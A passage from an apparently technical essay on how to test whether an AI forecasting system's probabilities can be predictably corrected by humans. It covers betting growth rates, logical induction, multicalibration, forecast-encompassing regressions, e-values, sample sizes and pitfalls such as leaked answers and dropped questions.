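She can't change q, so she should choose the b that maximizes p ln b + (1 − p) ln(1 − b). This is her expected logarithmic score for reporting b, and because that scoring rule is proper, the best choice is b = p. Her money is then multiplied by p/q if the answer is yes. The logarithm of p/q is ln p − ln q, which is the amount by which her log score exceeds the system's. The same is true if the answer is no, so her average growth rate equals her average gain in log score over the system, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

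In the 90/70 example, the human who combines both signals puts the system's answer at 95.5% when her signal agrees and 79.4% when it disagrees. Betting at the system's 90%, she can expect:

| Her signal | System's answer | Share of questions | $100 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Right | 63% | $106 |
| Agrees | Wrong | 3% | $45 |
| Disagrees | Right | 27% | $88 |
| Disagrees | Wrong | 7% | $206 |

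Her growth rate averages about 0.030 nats a question. Since ln 2 is 0.693, her stake doubles about every 23 questions. She can never lose more than she started with, and her gains have no limit, which is what it means to exploit a system's probabilities. The improvement in Brier score from 0.090 to 0.084 looked negligible, but over 100 questions it would typically turn $100 into about $2,000. Luck still matters a good deal, and she has about an 11% chance of being behind after those 100 questions. (Statisticians can also use the growing stake as a test.)

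She makes money when she combines her information with the system's estimate. If she ignored that estimate and bet on her own 70%, she would lose about 0.286 nats a question, and her money would halve every two or three questions.

The growth rate is also a natural measure of the size of an error. If the system says 50% and the right figure is 55%, a bettor who knows this doubles her money about every 140 questions. If the right figure is 51%, she needs almost 3,500. Against the insurer that mistakes a 1 in 1,000 risk for a 1 in 10,000 risk, she needs about 500 questions. Someone who cares about rare disasters will probably find this scale more useful than percentage points.

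### Why would anyone take the other side?

In the betting scheme, the system has to accept every bet at its stated probability. A counterparty free to refuse would behave differently. Suppose the system gives a probability of 90% and the human asks to buy "no" tickets at 10 cents. An ideal reasoner in the system's place would infer that her signal pointed to "no", raise the chance of "no" to 21% and stop offering tickets at that price.

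Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). If traders dislike risk, share a prior and have already made every trade that would benefit them all, new private information can't give them a reason to trade with each other. For a simple bet, the proof resembles Aumann's proof about disagreement. If it were common knowledge that Ann and Bob both wanted the bet, each would expect to gain in every situation consistent with that knowledge. Averaged over those situations using their shared prior, both gains would be positive. But the gains must add up to zero, because Bob loses whatever Ann wins.

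People do trade, because some need cash or want insurance, some have different priors, and some are mistaken. Still, a person offered a bet should ask which of these explains the offer. If Anyone Builds It imagines an uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he likes Super Mario. The people selling to him would rather have $14.81 than a share, and they presumably know about Super Mario too. After an evening playing a trading game, a commenter on Arbital described feeling that any single bet might have paid off, but that betting at all would lose money on average because the other players were so good.

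A system that must accept every bet gives no such warning, because it would accept whatever information it had. The bettor's only reason for caution is the stated probability. If she has taken that fully into account and still expects to profit, either she has found a predictable error in the system's estimates or she has made a mistake herself. She can tell which only by learning the answers to the questions.

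## Definitions for reasoners with limited computing power

A person can find a predictable error in a system's estimate without having any information that the system lacks. For example, a system estimating whether 8,633 is prime might check only whether 2, 3 or 5 divides it, and put the chance at 40%, roughly the share of primes among numbers of that size that pass those checks. A person who notices that 8,633 is 93² − 4², which equals (93 − 4) × (93 + 4), or 89 × 97, can correct the 40% to zero. The system could also do enough arithmetic to settle the question, but it didn't try this method.

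An ideal Bayesian could never be in the system's position, because the rules of probability require that if one claim implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the digits of π. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so an ideal Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The proof that a system has no predictable error whenever it knows everything we know assumed such a reasoner, one that had already drawn every conclusion its information supports.

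Scientists face the same problem when they lack a hypothesis. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain, and when Einstein developed general relativity, those observations became strong evidence for it. An ideal Bayesian would have had general relativity among its hypotheses from the start, but astronomers didn't, so Einstein could correct their predictions using data they already had.

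The remedy is to define efficiency against a stated class of correction strategies. As before, let X be the truth, A the system's estimate and K what the human knows. A correction strategy takes A and K and produces a number c between −1 and 1, which is positive if the estimate should go up, negative if it should go down and zero if it should stay where it is. The system is efficient relative to the class, with tolerance ε, if

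|E[c × (X − A)]| ≤ ε

for every strategy in the class. The average runs over the questions in the domain, so the definition also makes sense in mathematics, where the answers aren't random but we can still draw the questions at random.

If the class contains every possible strategy and ε is zero, this is the same as the earlier condition, E[X | A, K] = A, because one of the strategies would raise the estimates that are too low on average and lower the ones that are too high. Smaller classes give weaker conditions. Giving a team of forecasters three days for each question limits the class, though it is hard to say exactly which strategies they could find in that time.

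### Limits on memory and search

Hasanhodzic and colleagues call a market efficient with respect to certain resources, such as time or memory, if no strategy using only those resources can profit. They analyze the case of memory, where a trader with memory m sees the last m price changes and bets on a rise, bets on a fall or stays out.

Suppose a price moves up or down by one unit each day, in a four-day cycle. Fair coin tosses decide the first three moves. The fourth is the product of those three, counting a rise as +1 and a fall as −1, so up, down, down leads to a rise. Then the cycle starts again with new tosses.

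A trader with memory two has no way to profit from this. On the fourth day she remembers the second and third moves, but the answer also depends on the first:

| First move (forgotten) | Second move | Third move | Fourth move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Down | Up | Up | Down |
| Up | Up | Down | Down |
| Down | Up | Down | Up |

Whatever she remembers, the fourth move is equally likely to be a rise or a fall, and the other three moves are always independent coin tosses. A trader with memory three can multiply the last three moves together every day and bet on the result, without knowing where she is in the cycle. She is always right about the fourth move and right half the time about the others, so she wins on 62.5% of days.

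The same construction works for any memory length m. With a longer cycle, a market can be unpredictable to everyone with memory m but predictable to anyone with memory m + 1. Passing every test of one size therefore doesn't guarantee passing tests that are one step more complex.

Correcting errors with limited resources can also create new ones. In another version of the model, each correct bet moves a return one step toward zero and each wrong bet moves it one step further away. Suppose a fall and then a rise leads to another fall two times out of three. A trader with memory two bets on a fall every time, and on the third occasion pushes an already large rise even higher. After several rounds this produces a bubble, which doesn't form if the trader has memory three. Hasanhodzic and colleagues also construct a market in which a trader with a long memory can earn more after a trader with a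 short memory has acted. Developers who patched an AI system's estimates with a crude rule could similarly introduce new errors.

Maymin (2009) argues in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* that prices can reflect all the information in past prices only if P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions a computer can check that fast. Most computer scientists think that NP is larger than P. A trader who can buy, sell or stay out each day has 3ⁿ possible strategies over n days. Checking one strategy takes a single pass through the data, but there are about 10¹¹⁹ strategies for a year of 250 trading days.

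This count doesn't show that the search is hard. Maymin points out that one of those strategies, buying on every day that the price rose, always fits the past perfectly, so he considers only rules that look back a fixed number of days. But the best such rule can be easy to find. In the repeating markets of Hasanhodzic and colleagues, a trader only has to note whether rises or falls are more common after each recent pattern. Maymin's full result also needs a model of normal returns to determine which profits are significant, and the half of the proof that uses a market to solve hard problems needs further technical assumptions.

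Finding a correction is often harder than checking it. Discovering that 8,633 is 89 × 97 takes some ingenuity, but anyone can do the multiplication. This is one reason it matters so much whether people may consult another AI, since they can check corrections they would never have found themselves.

### Prices on mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a reasoner can be efficient in the long run relative to every strategy in a class far too large to list.

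"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner that puts a price between $0 and $1 on every sentence in a formal language and revises the prices each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. The time each trader takes to choose its trades may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

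The definition of exploitation has to deal with shares whose value nobody knows yet. An assignment of "true" and "false" to all the sentences is plausible on a given day if it agrees with everything proved so far and obeys the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". Each plausible assignment gives the trader's cash and shares a definite total value. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values, taken across all days and all assignments plausible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

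Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10.

| Day | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | $5 | $5 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $500 |

The trader is never down by more than $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the reasoner. If it had bought shares in a sentence that nobody ever proves or refutes, its lowest plausible net worth would have fallen by 50 cents a day forever, so it wouldn't have exploited the reasoner.

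A trader can also profit without finding out which sentences are true. Suppose it buys ten shares in one conjecture at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If someone then proves that at least one of the conjectures is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody learns which. So some predictable errors show up as inconsistencies between a system's estimates before any individual answer is known.

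The traders' orders must change continuously as prices change. Without this rule, a trader could profit at any price from a sentence like "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". It would buy when the price is below 50 cents, which makes the sentence true, and sell at any other price, which makes it false. If its orders must change continuously, a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price. This amounts to giving the traders prices only to a limited precision. It is one way to handle the paradoxical claims that troubled Christiano. The price settles so close to 50 cents that the traders can't tell which side of it the price will fall on.

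Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any process that publishes proofs, some computer program is a logical inductor. Their program lists all the allowed traders, gives each a budget and combines them into one trader in which each has a fixed share. On day n, the program looks for prices at which this combined trader can't gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that raises the price of everything the giant trader would buy and lowers the price of everything it would sell, while keeping prices between $0 and $1. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the giant trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it can't gain. The program finds a close enough approximation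 by brute force, which keeps the giant trader's total gain below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the reasoner, the giant trader's gains would also be unlimited, so none of them can.

Several guarantees follow, and the one closest to epistemic efficiency is about bias. It applies to any endless list of mathematical questions that a program can write down quickly and that proofs will eventually settle. Suppose any quick rule picks out infinitely many of these questions, such as "those priced between 70 and 80 cents". The average gap between price and truth on the questions picked so far then keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero, so if it converges, its limit is zero.

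The average gap between a reasoner's probabilities and the actual answers may not go to zero when many questions share an answer. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine questions that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every answer in a block depends on the same digit of π, which is too far along for anyone to compute yet, so the right probability for each question is 50%. But if the answers in the fourth block are all "yes", then at least 90% of the first 1,111 answers are "yes", and a reasoner that gave the right probabilities will look badly calibrated. The average gap goes to zero if the rule for selecting questions picks ones far enough apart that a fast program can work out each answer before the next question comes up. Grading forecasters on hundreds of questions about the same election raises the same problem.

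A logical inductor also learns to trust its later self. Roughly, if it learned that its later probability for a sentence would be above 95%, its current probability would be at least 95%. This is close to total trust, except that it allows for paradoxical sentences. The property relates the inductor only to a reasoner with the same methods and more time, so it doesn't tell us how the inductor compares with people.

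### A guarantee with no deadline

A trader who notices that the reasoner gives 8,633 a 40% chance of being prime can sell a share for 40 cents and keep the money, because 8,633 is composite. A single profit like this doesn't count as exploitation, however bad the price was, because the reasoner only has to stop making the same type of error eventually.

The general version of the trick that worked on 8,633 is to round a number's square root up to a whole number, square that, and subtract the original number. If the result is also a square, the original number isn't prime, unless it is very small. A program can check this quickly, so as numbers that meet this condition come up on the list, a logical inductor must eventually assign a low probability to each one being prime. It might assign too high a probability to a billion of them before it does.

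Nobody can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could tell us, for every provable sentence and every price below $1, a day after which the sentence would always stay above that price. We could then find out whether any given sentence was provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day when the sentence was at or below some price after the program's deadline for that price. One of the two searches must succeed, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can tell, in general, which sentences are provable.

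Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days. For example, we could set every price to zero for the first million days. So no finite record can confirm or refute the claim that a system is a logical inductor, even if the record contains a thousand glaring errors. If a company proved the claim about its product, its customers would still learn nothing about next year's estimates.

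Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It tries every quick method of detecting patterns, one after another, rather than coming up with new theories as Einstein did. But it shows that a reasoner can meet an exact standard of efficiency without already knowing every consequence of what it knows.

### Standards that finite data can test

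Two ideas from computer science apply the same approach to ordinary predictions and finite data. The first is multicalibration, the subject of *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups, which may overlap, if it is approximately calibrated within each of them. The paper is mainly about discrimination, but the idea also applies to the election forecaster who is 10 points too high in rural seats and 10 points too low in urban ones. That forecaster is not multicalibrated if rural seats are one of the groups.

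The paper proves that for any collection of large groups, a multicalibrated predictor exists that is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. A simplified version of the procedure shows why. It starts by giving everyone a prediction of 50%. It then finds some people in the same group with the same prediction whose average outcome differs from that prediction by more than the tolerance, moves their prediction to that average, and repeats. If these people make up a share g of the population and their prediction was off by δ, the change lowers the overall Brier score by gδ².

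If we only correct sets that contain at least 1% of the population and are off by at least 5 points, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. The score starts at 0.25 and can't go below zero, so the procedure must stop within 10,000 corrections. (With real data, we also have to estimate the averages.)

The second idea, from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), compares real outcomes with simulated ones. Suppose a system gives every patient a probability of returning to the hospital. We pick a patient at random and give a computer program, called a tester, either what really happened or the result of tossing a coin weighted by the system's probability. The tester then accepts or rejects. The system passes if, for every tester in the class, the chance of acceptance differs by at most ε between real and simulated results.

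This condition is the same as the one for correction strategies. Suppose the tester accepts a "yes" for this patient with probability a₁ and a "no" with probability a₀. It then accepts the real outcome with probability X·a₁ + (1 − X)·a₀ and the simulated one with probability A·a₁ + (1 − A)·a₀. The difference is (a₁ − a₀)(X − A), so the tester acts as a correction strategy with c = a₁ − a₀.

Epistemic efficiency corresponds to the version in which the testers can see the predictions. In the "no-access" version, which *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) analyzes, they see only the patient and the outcome. The system that forecast fair coin tosses by choosing 0% or 100% at random could pass the no-access version, but it would fail if the testers could see its predictions.

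We can check these conditions, unlike the guarantees for logical inductors. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,000 independent questions are enough to measure E[c × (X − A)] to within 0.05 for a single strategy, with 95% confidence. For a million strategies at once, about 14,000 are enough. This works only if we choose the strategies before looking at the answers, and the results apply only to future questions from the same source.

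The tolerance ε can hide serious errors in small groups. If a system's estimate is 20 percentage points too high for one patient in a hundred, a tester that flags exactly those patients finds a difference of only 0.002. A tolerance of 0.05 would allow the system to be completely wrong about one patient in twenty-five. We should choose ε based on the smallest group we care about.

Larger classes of testers give stronger guarantees. *Outcome Indistinguishability* considers the extreme case in which the class contains every efficient computation. Even a very skeptical scientist could not then refute the system's predictions just by observing outcomes. But nobody could run all those tests, so in practice we have to choose a class we can search.

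### When human judgment is one of the tests

We can record a doctor's forecasts and use them as data, even though nobody can write her judgment down as a program. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) divides cases into subsets within which no model in a given class can improve the prediction of the outcome any further. It then checks whether the human's forecasts still vary with the outcome inside a subset. If their covariance with the outcome is large enough, no model in the class can fully explain the information the forecasts contain about it. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) suggests using the human's forecasts to predict the outcome within each subset.

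In the 90/70 example, the check can be applied to all the questions on which the system gives "yes" a 90% chance. If the human's signal is a garbled copy of the system's, the answer is "yes" 90% of the time whether she says 70% or 30%, and the covariance is zero. If the two signals' errors are independent, the answer is "yes" 95.5% of the time when she says 70% and 79.4% of the time when she says 30%, and the covariance is 0.0144. This check can therefore distinguish the two cases, which was not possible using the separate records of the system and the human.

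A positive result has two possible explanations. The doctor may have seen something that isn't in the data, such as how pale the patient was, or she may have used the same data in a way that the models can't, like the trader with the longer memory. Adding more powerful models to the class can help tell these apart. If one of them predicts everything that her forecasts did, she probably had no extra information.

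A negative result is harder to interpret, because people can know things their forecasts don't reflect, like the human who says 50% about floods even when she knows the river gauge is faulty. Covariance can also miss a relationship that isn't linear. For example, a doctor might forecast 50% for the sickest patients, and either 10% or 90% for patients who are all equally healthy.

We can avoid both problems by showing people the system's estimates and using their corrections as the values of c. The class of strategies then consists of whatever these people would do in the time allowed, which is what the original definition was about. However, people are much less convenient to test with than programs, which can apply the same rule to 14,000 questions overnight. A panel of doctors will get tired, change their minds and need to be paid.

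### Would a smarter system have to be efficient?

The argument that a smarter system would find and correct any bias we can find depends on an extra premise. Once we have specified a class of strategies, we can work out what that premise is.

Suppose the system chooses the estimates with the lowest average squared error among all those it is able to produce. Suppose also that one of our strategies, c, finds an average error: E[c × (X − A)] = δ, where δ is above zero. If we add a small multiple of c to the estimates, say λc, their average squared error becomes

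E(X − A − λc)² = E(X − A)² − 2λδ + λ²E[c²].

When λ is small enough, the second term outweighs the third, so the corrected estimates are more accurate. If the system could have produced the corrected estimates itself, it would have chosen them. Since it didn't, they must have been beyond its reach. (If δ is below zero, we subtract the multiple instead.)

So the argument works if the system's hypotheses and methods include ours, so that it can make every correction we can, and if it finds the best estimates it can produce. This is an exact version of Yudkowsky's remark that the system must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that people use.

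A system can have all our information and be much more accurate than us on average without being epistemically efficient relative to us. Consider a system that tests whether numbers up to 10,000 are prime by dividing them by every prime up to 83. This settles all but 1,215 of them. Of those, 1,206 are prime, so the system gives all 1,215 a 99.3% chance of being prime, which makes it perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is about 0.0009. A person whose only method is the rule about squares can show that about a tenth of the numbers aren't prime, and she gives each of the others a 14% chance of being prime. Her Brier score is about 0.11, more than a hundred times worse.

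But her rule catches all nine of the numbers that the system wrongly rates as almost certainly prime, including 8,633 and 9,991 (which is 100² − 3²). In each case she can correct the system's estimate from 99.3% to zero. The system is vastly better at the task than her, but it doesn't have her method.

A good average score limits how much we can gain from corrections, since no correction can bring the score below zero. The formula gδ² implies that a system with a Brier score of 0.0009 can be predictably wrong by 20 percentage points on at most about 2% of questions. That is reassuring if all errors are about equally harmful, but much less so if a rare error could be a disaster, or if an opponent can choose the questions, as people did when they found ways to beat superhuman Go programs.

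The best case for the missing premise is that an AI trained on most of what people have written will have encountered most of our methods. The rule about squares, for instance, goes back to Fermat and is in many textbooks. But a system that can explain a method may not apply it to a given question, and there may be too many methods to try them all. Its training data will also include little about skills that people have never put into words. To test whether a system has used a method, we can describe the method to it and ask for its estimates again. If the new estimates are more accurate and have moved in the direction we predicted, the system had not used the method the first time.

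## Testing the claim on questions that get answers

Once the answers are known, we can check whether people could predict a system's errors. The order of the steps matters, because people who make decisions about the check after seeing the answers can reach almost any conclusion they like.

1. Fix the source of the questions, the closing date, the groups of questions to examine, the tolerance and the test. Leave a copy with someone outside the project.
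2. Record the system's estimates and the humans' own estimates, with the time of each, before either side sees the other's. Then show the humans the system's estimates and record their corrections.
3. Wait for the answers. Someone who hasn't seen the estimates should rule on unclear cases.
4. Run the test.
5. Correct the result for the number of tests tried, including any that led nowhere.

The system must not see the humans' estimates first. Suppose that events to which a panel gives a 70% chance happen 90% of the time. A program that outputs 90% whenever the panel gives 70% will beat the panel without any knowledge of the subject. Foster and Hart (2023) show in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can beat any miscalibrated rival by reporting how often the event has happened so far when the rival gave the same forecast as today's. It is fair for the humans to correct the system's estimates this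 way, because the system's track record is part of what they know.

### Comparing scores

The most common test subtracts the system's Brier score from the human's on each question. It then divides the average difference by its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in that average. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the best-known version in 1995. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic that works with many grading rules.

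In the 90/70 example, the difference averages 0.12, with a standard deviation of about 0.30 across questions. After 100 questions the standard error is 0.03, so we can expect a difference about four standard errors from zero, which would almost never happen by chance. We could then be confident that the system is more accurate than the human. But she can still correct its estimates, so even a decisive win on this test isn't evidence of efficiency.

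Smaller differences in skill take far longer to detect. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, list several forecasts for the seven games of the 2019 World Series, including those of an imaginary fan who gave the Washington Nationals at least a 60% chance every time. The fan's Brier score was 0.274, better than the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight (0.302) and the Las Vegas betting odds (0.295). Saying 50% before every game would have beaten all three. Choe and Ramdas also compared FiveThirtyEight with the betting odds over 25,165 baseball games. They found that the odds did better on average, but they could be confident of this only from about the 10,000th game on.

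The result also applies only to the forecasts on record. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold complains that researchers often use the test to compare models, when he and Mariano meant it for comparing forecasts. If an AI company updates its system, the old record may not show how well the new version forecasts.

### Asking whether the human estimate predicts the error

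A regression can test efficiency more directly. Economists have long checked forecasts by finding the line that best relates the truth to the estimate, a method usually traced to Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. If the line is

truth = α + β × estimate,

then an efficient system should have α = 0 and β = 1, apart from chance. The system whose cattle weights are always 2% too high has a β of about 0.98, so this test would catch it.

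To find out what the human's estimate adds, we include it in the regression too. If its weight is zero, the system's forecast "encompasses" hers, a term Yock Chong and David Hendry introduced in 1986. A nonzero weight means her estimate predicts the system's error.

The result depends heavily on how we set up the regression. A common version fits a weighted average of the two estimates, so the weights must add up to one. In the 90/70 example, the best weight on the human is then about 0.10, and the Brier score falls only from 0.0900 to 0.0886. If the weights can take any values and both estimates are measured from 50%, the best weights are 0.94 on the system and 0.40 on the human. The score then falls to 0.0842, the same as for the full Bayesian combination.

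| | Signals agree | Signals disagree |
|---|---|---|
| System's probability for its answer | 90% | 90% |
| Best weighted average | 88% | 84% |
| Regression with free weights | 95.5% | 79.4% |
| How often the answer is right | 95.5% | 79.4% |

The weighted average does badly because the human's 70% is below the system's 90% even when she agrees with it. Her agreement should raise the estimate, but averaging always lowers it. An analyst who tried only this version would find about a quarter of the improvement that the human makes possible.

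We also get this version by testing the identity for squared errors, in which an efficient system's advantage equals the average squared disagreement. On each question, we subtract the system's squared error and the squared disagreement from the human's squared error, which leaves −2(X − A)(H − A). This averages zero exactly when the best weight on the human is zero.

Even a regression with free weights can miss a nonlinear correction. Suppose the flood system forecasts either 90% or 10%, equally often, and a human notes which days the gauge is faulty. On those days the 90% forecasts are 10 points too high and the 10% forecasts are 10 points too low. These errors average zero, so a regression that includes her note gives it no weight. The regression will detect the error if we also include her note multiplied by the forecast's signed distance from 50%.

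Another check can begin before any answers arrive, because the revisions of an efficient forecast are unpredictable too. In 1987, William Nordhaus suggested testing whether a forecaster's last revision predicts the next one. It would if, for example, a system tended to go from 50% to 60% on some news and then to 65% without any further news.

### Letting the human bet

The betting scheme from the discussion of markets also works as a statistical test. If the system's probability q is right given everything the human knows, and she puts a share b of her money on "yes" and the rest on "no", her money is multiplied on average by

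q × b/q + (1 − q) × (1 − b)/(1 − q) = b + (1 − b) = 1.

So if she makes a lot of money, either she was lucky or the system isn't efficient relative to her.

If the system is efficient, she has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long she plays. Suppose she plans to stop if she reaches $20. Every bet is fair, so her expected final wealth can't be more than $1. Since her wealth can never fall below zero, a chance of more than one in twenty of reaching $20 would be enough to push that expectation above $1. The 5% limit is a case of Ville's inequality, which Choe and Ramdas build their method on.

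Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, call such a multiple of the starting stake an e-value. Its main advantage is that the tester can look at the results at any time and stop when she likes. Doing this with an ordinary test raises the false-alarm rate. In one of their simulations with 600 forecasts, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate had a rate of 12% when the tester also looked after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts and stopped at any significant result.

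In the 90/70 example, the human's money grows by about 0.030 nats per question. A 20-fold gain is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so she needs about 100 independent questions on average. The growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the system's error, so if the error were about a third as large, her money would grow a tenth as fast and she would need about 1,000 questions.

Henzi and Ziegel test two kinds of claim, and the difference matters for efficiency. The first is that one forecast has a better expected Brier score than a rival, which is true when it is closer to the right probability. The second is that the forecast is better under every proper scoring rule, which is false whenever the right probability is on the rival's side of it. When the signals disagree, the system gives its answer 90%, the human gives the same answer 30%, and the right figure is 79%. The system passes the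 first test because 79% is closer to 90% than to 30%, but it fails the second because the right figure is below 90%, in the direction of the human's forecast. The best bet in the second test has the same payoffs as the scheme above.

Choe and Ramdas object to tests of this kind because the tests assume that one forecaster is at least as good as the other at every moment, which we rarely believe of two unrelated forecasters. Rejecting that assumption shows only that there was some exception, so they test average performance instead. Testing the average is sensible for choosing between two weather services, but efficiency is a claim about every question, so the stricter test is better for our purpose.

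Testing by betting usually needs more data than a conventional test. Henzi and Ziegel compared two methods of predicting rain at Zurich airport five days ahead, with Brier scores of 0.156 and 0.165 on about 1,600 days. A Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value below 0.0001, but the e-value was 15, just short of the threshold of 20. The betting test is weaker here partly because five-day forecasts overlap. A bettor has to place new bets before the old ones are settled, so Henzi and Ziegel in effect divide the money among five separate accounts.

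### How many questions, and how many tests

The tests need very different amounts of data. The table shows roughly how many independent questions each one needs for an 80% chance of a significant result in the 90/70 example, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Test | Questions needed | What a significant result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Score comparison | 40 | The system is more accurate |
| Regression with free weights | 130 | The human can improve on the system |
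| Regression with weights that add up to one | 670 | The human can improve on the system |
| Betting at the right odds until a 20-fold gain | 150 | The human can improve on the system |

A study with 40 questions will therefore probably show that the system beats the human. But even with the better regression, the study has only about a 40% chance of showing that she can correct the system. The researchers may well report that the system won and that they found no sign that people could improve its estimates. Both statements would be true, but many readers would wrongly conclude that the system was efficient.

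To support a claim of efficiency, we have to show that any predictable error is smaller than our tolerance. The earlier claim about the Metaculus Pros, for example, allows a gap of 5 percentage points in any group of questions they name. Suppose the system's probabilities for a group are all near 30% and exactly right. With 50 questions in the group, the 95% interval for the gap would be about 13 points either way, which is too wide to confirm the claim. We would need about 720 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming it. A single season's tournament has about 100 questions, which is too few to confirm the claim but could refute it if the error was large.

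Trying many tests creates the opposite problem. If a system is efficient and critics try 20 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will wrongly find an error. The simplest remedy is to divide the level by the number of tests, so that each must be significant at 0.25%. With the free regression, this raises the number of questions needed from about 130 to about 290, a modest increase for 20 tests.

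Bettors can make the same correction by sharing a purse. Henzi and Ziegel point out that the average of several e-values is itself an e-value. If 20 strategies each start with a twentieth of the money, we count only a 20-fold gain in the total. Should 19 of them lose everything, the last must multiply its share by 400. In the 90/70 example that takes about 200 questions instead of 100. (*Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the approach to comparing many forecasting models at once.)

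### How a test can mislead

Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose we ask 20 questions about each of ten elections, and the system's errors within an election have a correlation of 0.3. The 200 questions then provide about as much information as 200/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or 30, independent ones. A typical sign of such correlation is that nearly all the errors on one topic are in the same direction. We can correct for it by treating each election as one observation.

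Betting doesn't solve this unless each answer arrives before the next bet. Suppose ten states are certain to vote the same way, and each party is equally likely to win them all. A system that gives "yes" 50% in every state is right. Now suppose a bettor puts 80% of her money on "yes" and 20% on "no" in each state. If we multiply the results as if the bets came one after another, her money grows about 110-fold (1.6¹⁰) half the time, even though the system made no mistake. If she instead splits her money evenly among the ten states and bets each share the same way, she ends with either 1.6 or 0.4 times what she had, so she breaks even on average.

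The usual corrections for related forecasts can also fail. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that tests of accuracy and encompassing often produce negative variance estimates when forecasts are made several steps ahead and data are scarce. These errors are easy to spot because a variance can't be negative. An estimate that is positive but much too small is worse, because it looks normal and makes chance differences seem significant.

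If the system has already seen the answers, it will look efficient because nobody can improve on estimates made with knowledge of the outcome. Two signs of this are near-certain estimates on questions that were very uncertain at the time, and a sharp fall in accuracy on events after the system's training ended. The safest test uses only events that haven't happened yet. Leaks can also favor the humans. If news breaks an hour after the system's estimate and the Pros send their corrections that evening, they will seem to have found errors that nobody could have predicted when the estimate was made. The procedure records times for this reason.

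Dropping questions once their outcomes are known can hide a large error. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance to each of 100 events, and only 70 of them happen. If its owner removes 12 of the 30 failures on the grounds that their wording was ambiguous, 70 of the remaining 88 events happened, or 79.5%, and the system looks calibrated. Anyone can catch this by comparing the number of questions in the results with the number registered at the start.

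### Passing without knowing anything

Some tests, such as calibration, are so weak that a forecaster can pass them while knowing nothing. In an example from Foster and Hart, wet and dry days alternate for six days. One forecaster correctly gives the chance of rain as 100% and 0% in turn, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, although the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

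The second forecaster was lucky that it rained on exactly half of the days. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that he doesn't need luck if he can choose his forecasts partly at random. Without randomness, some pattern of weather would always leave him miscalibrated. For example, it could rain whenever he said less than 50% and stay dry otherwise, so that all of his 30% days would be wet. But if he tosses a coin to choose between two forecasts, and the weather can't depend on the toss, he can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does.

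He can do this by keeping a running total for each percentage, which is the number of wet days on which he used it minus the number of wet days it implied. The total for 0% can't be negative, and the total for 100% can't be positive. So either some percentage has a total of zero, and he uses that, or the total changes from positive to negative between two neighboring percentages, and he picks one of them at random. If the total is +3 for 40% and −1 for 41%, he says 40% with probability 1/4 and 41% with probability 3/4.

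If it rains, either the 40% total gets worse or the 41% total gets better, depending on the toss. If it stays dry, either the 40% total gets better or the 41% total gets worse. He uses the percentage with the larger total less often, so the expected harm and benefit almost cancel whatever the weather, and the totals stay small compared with the number of days. He can make the remaining gap between forecasts and frequencies as small as he likes by using finer percentages.

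Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that the problem extends beyond calibration. If a test uses only forecasts and outcomes and never rejects a forecaster who gives the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can pass it on every possible sequence of outcomes.

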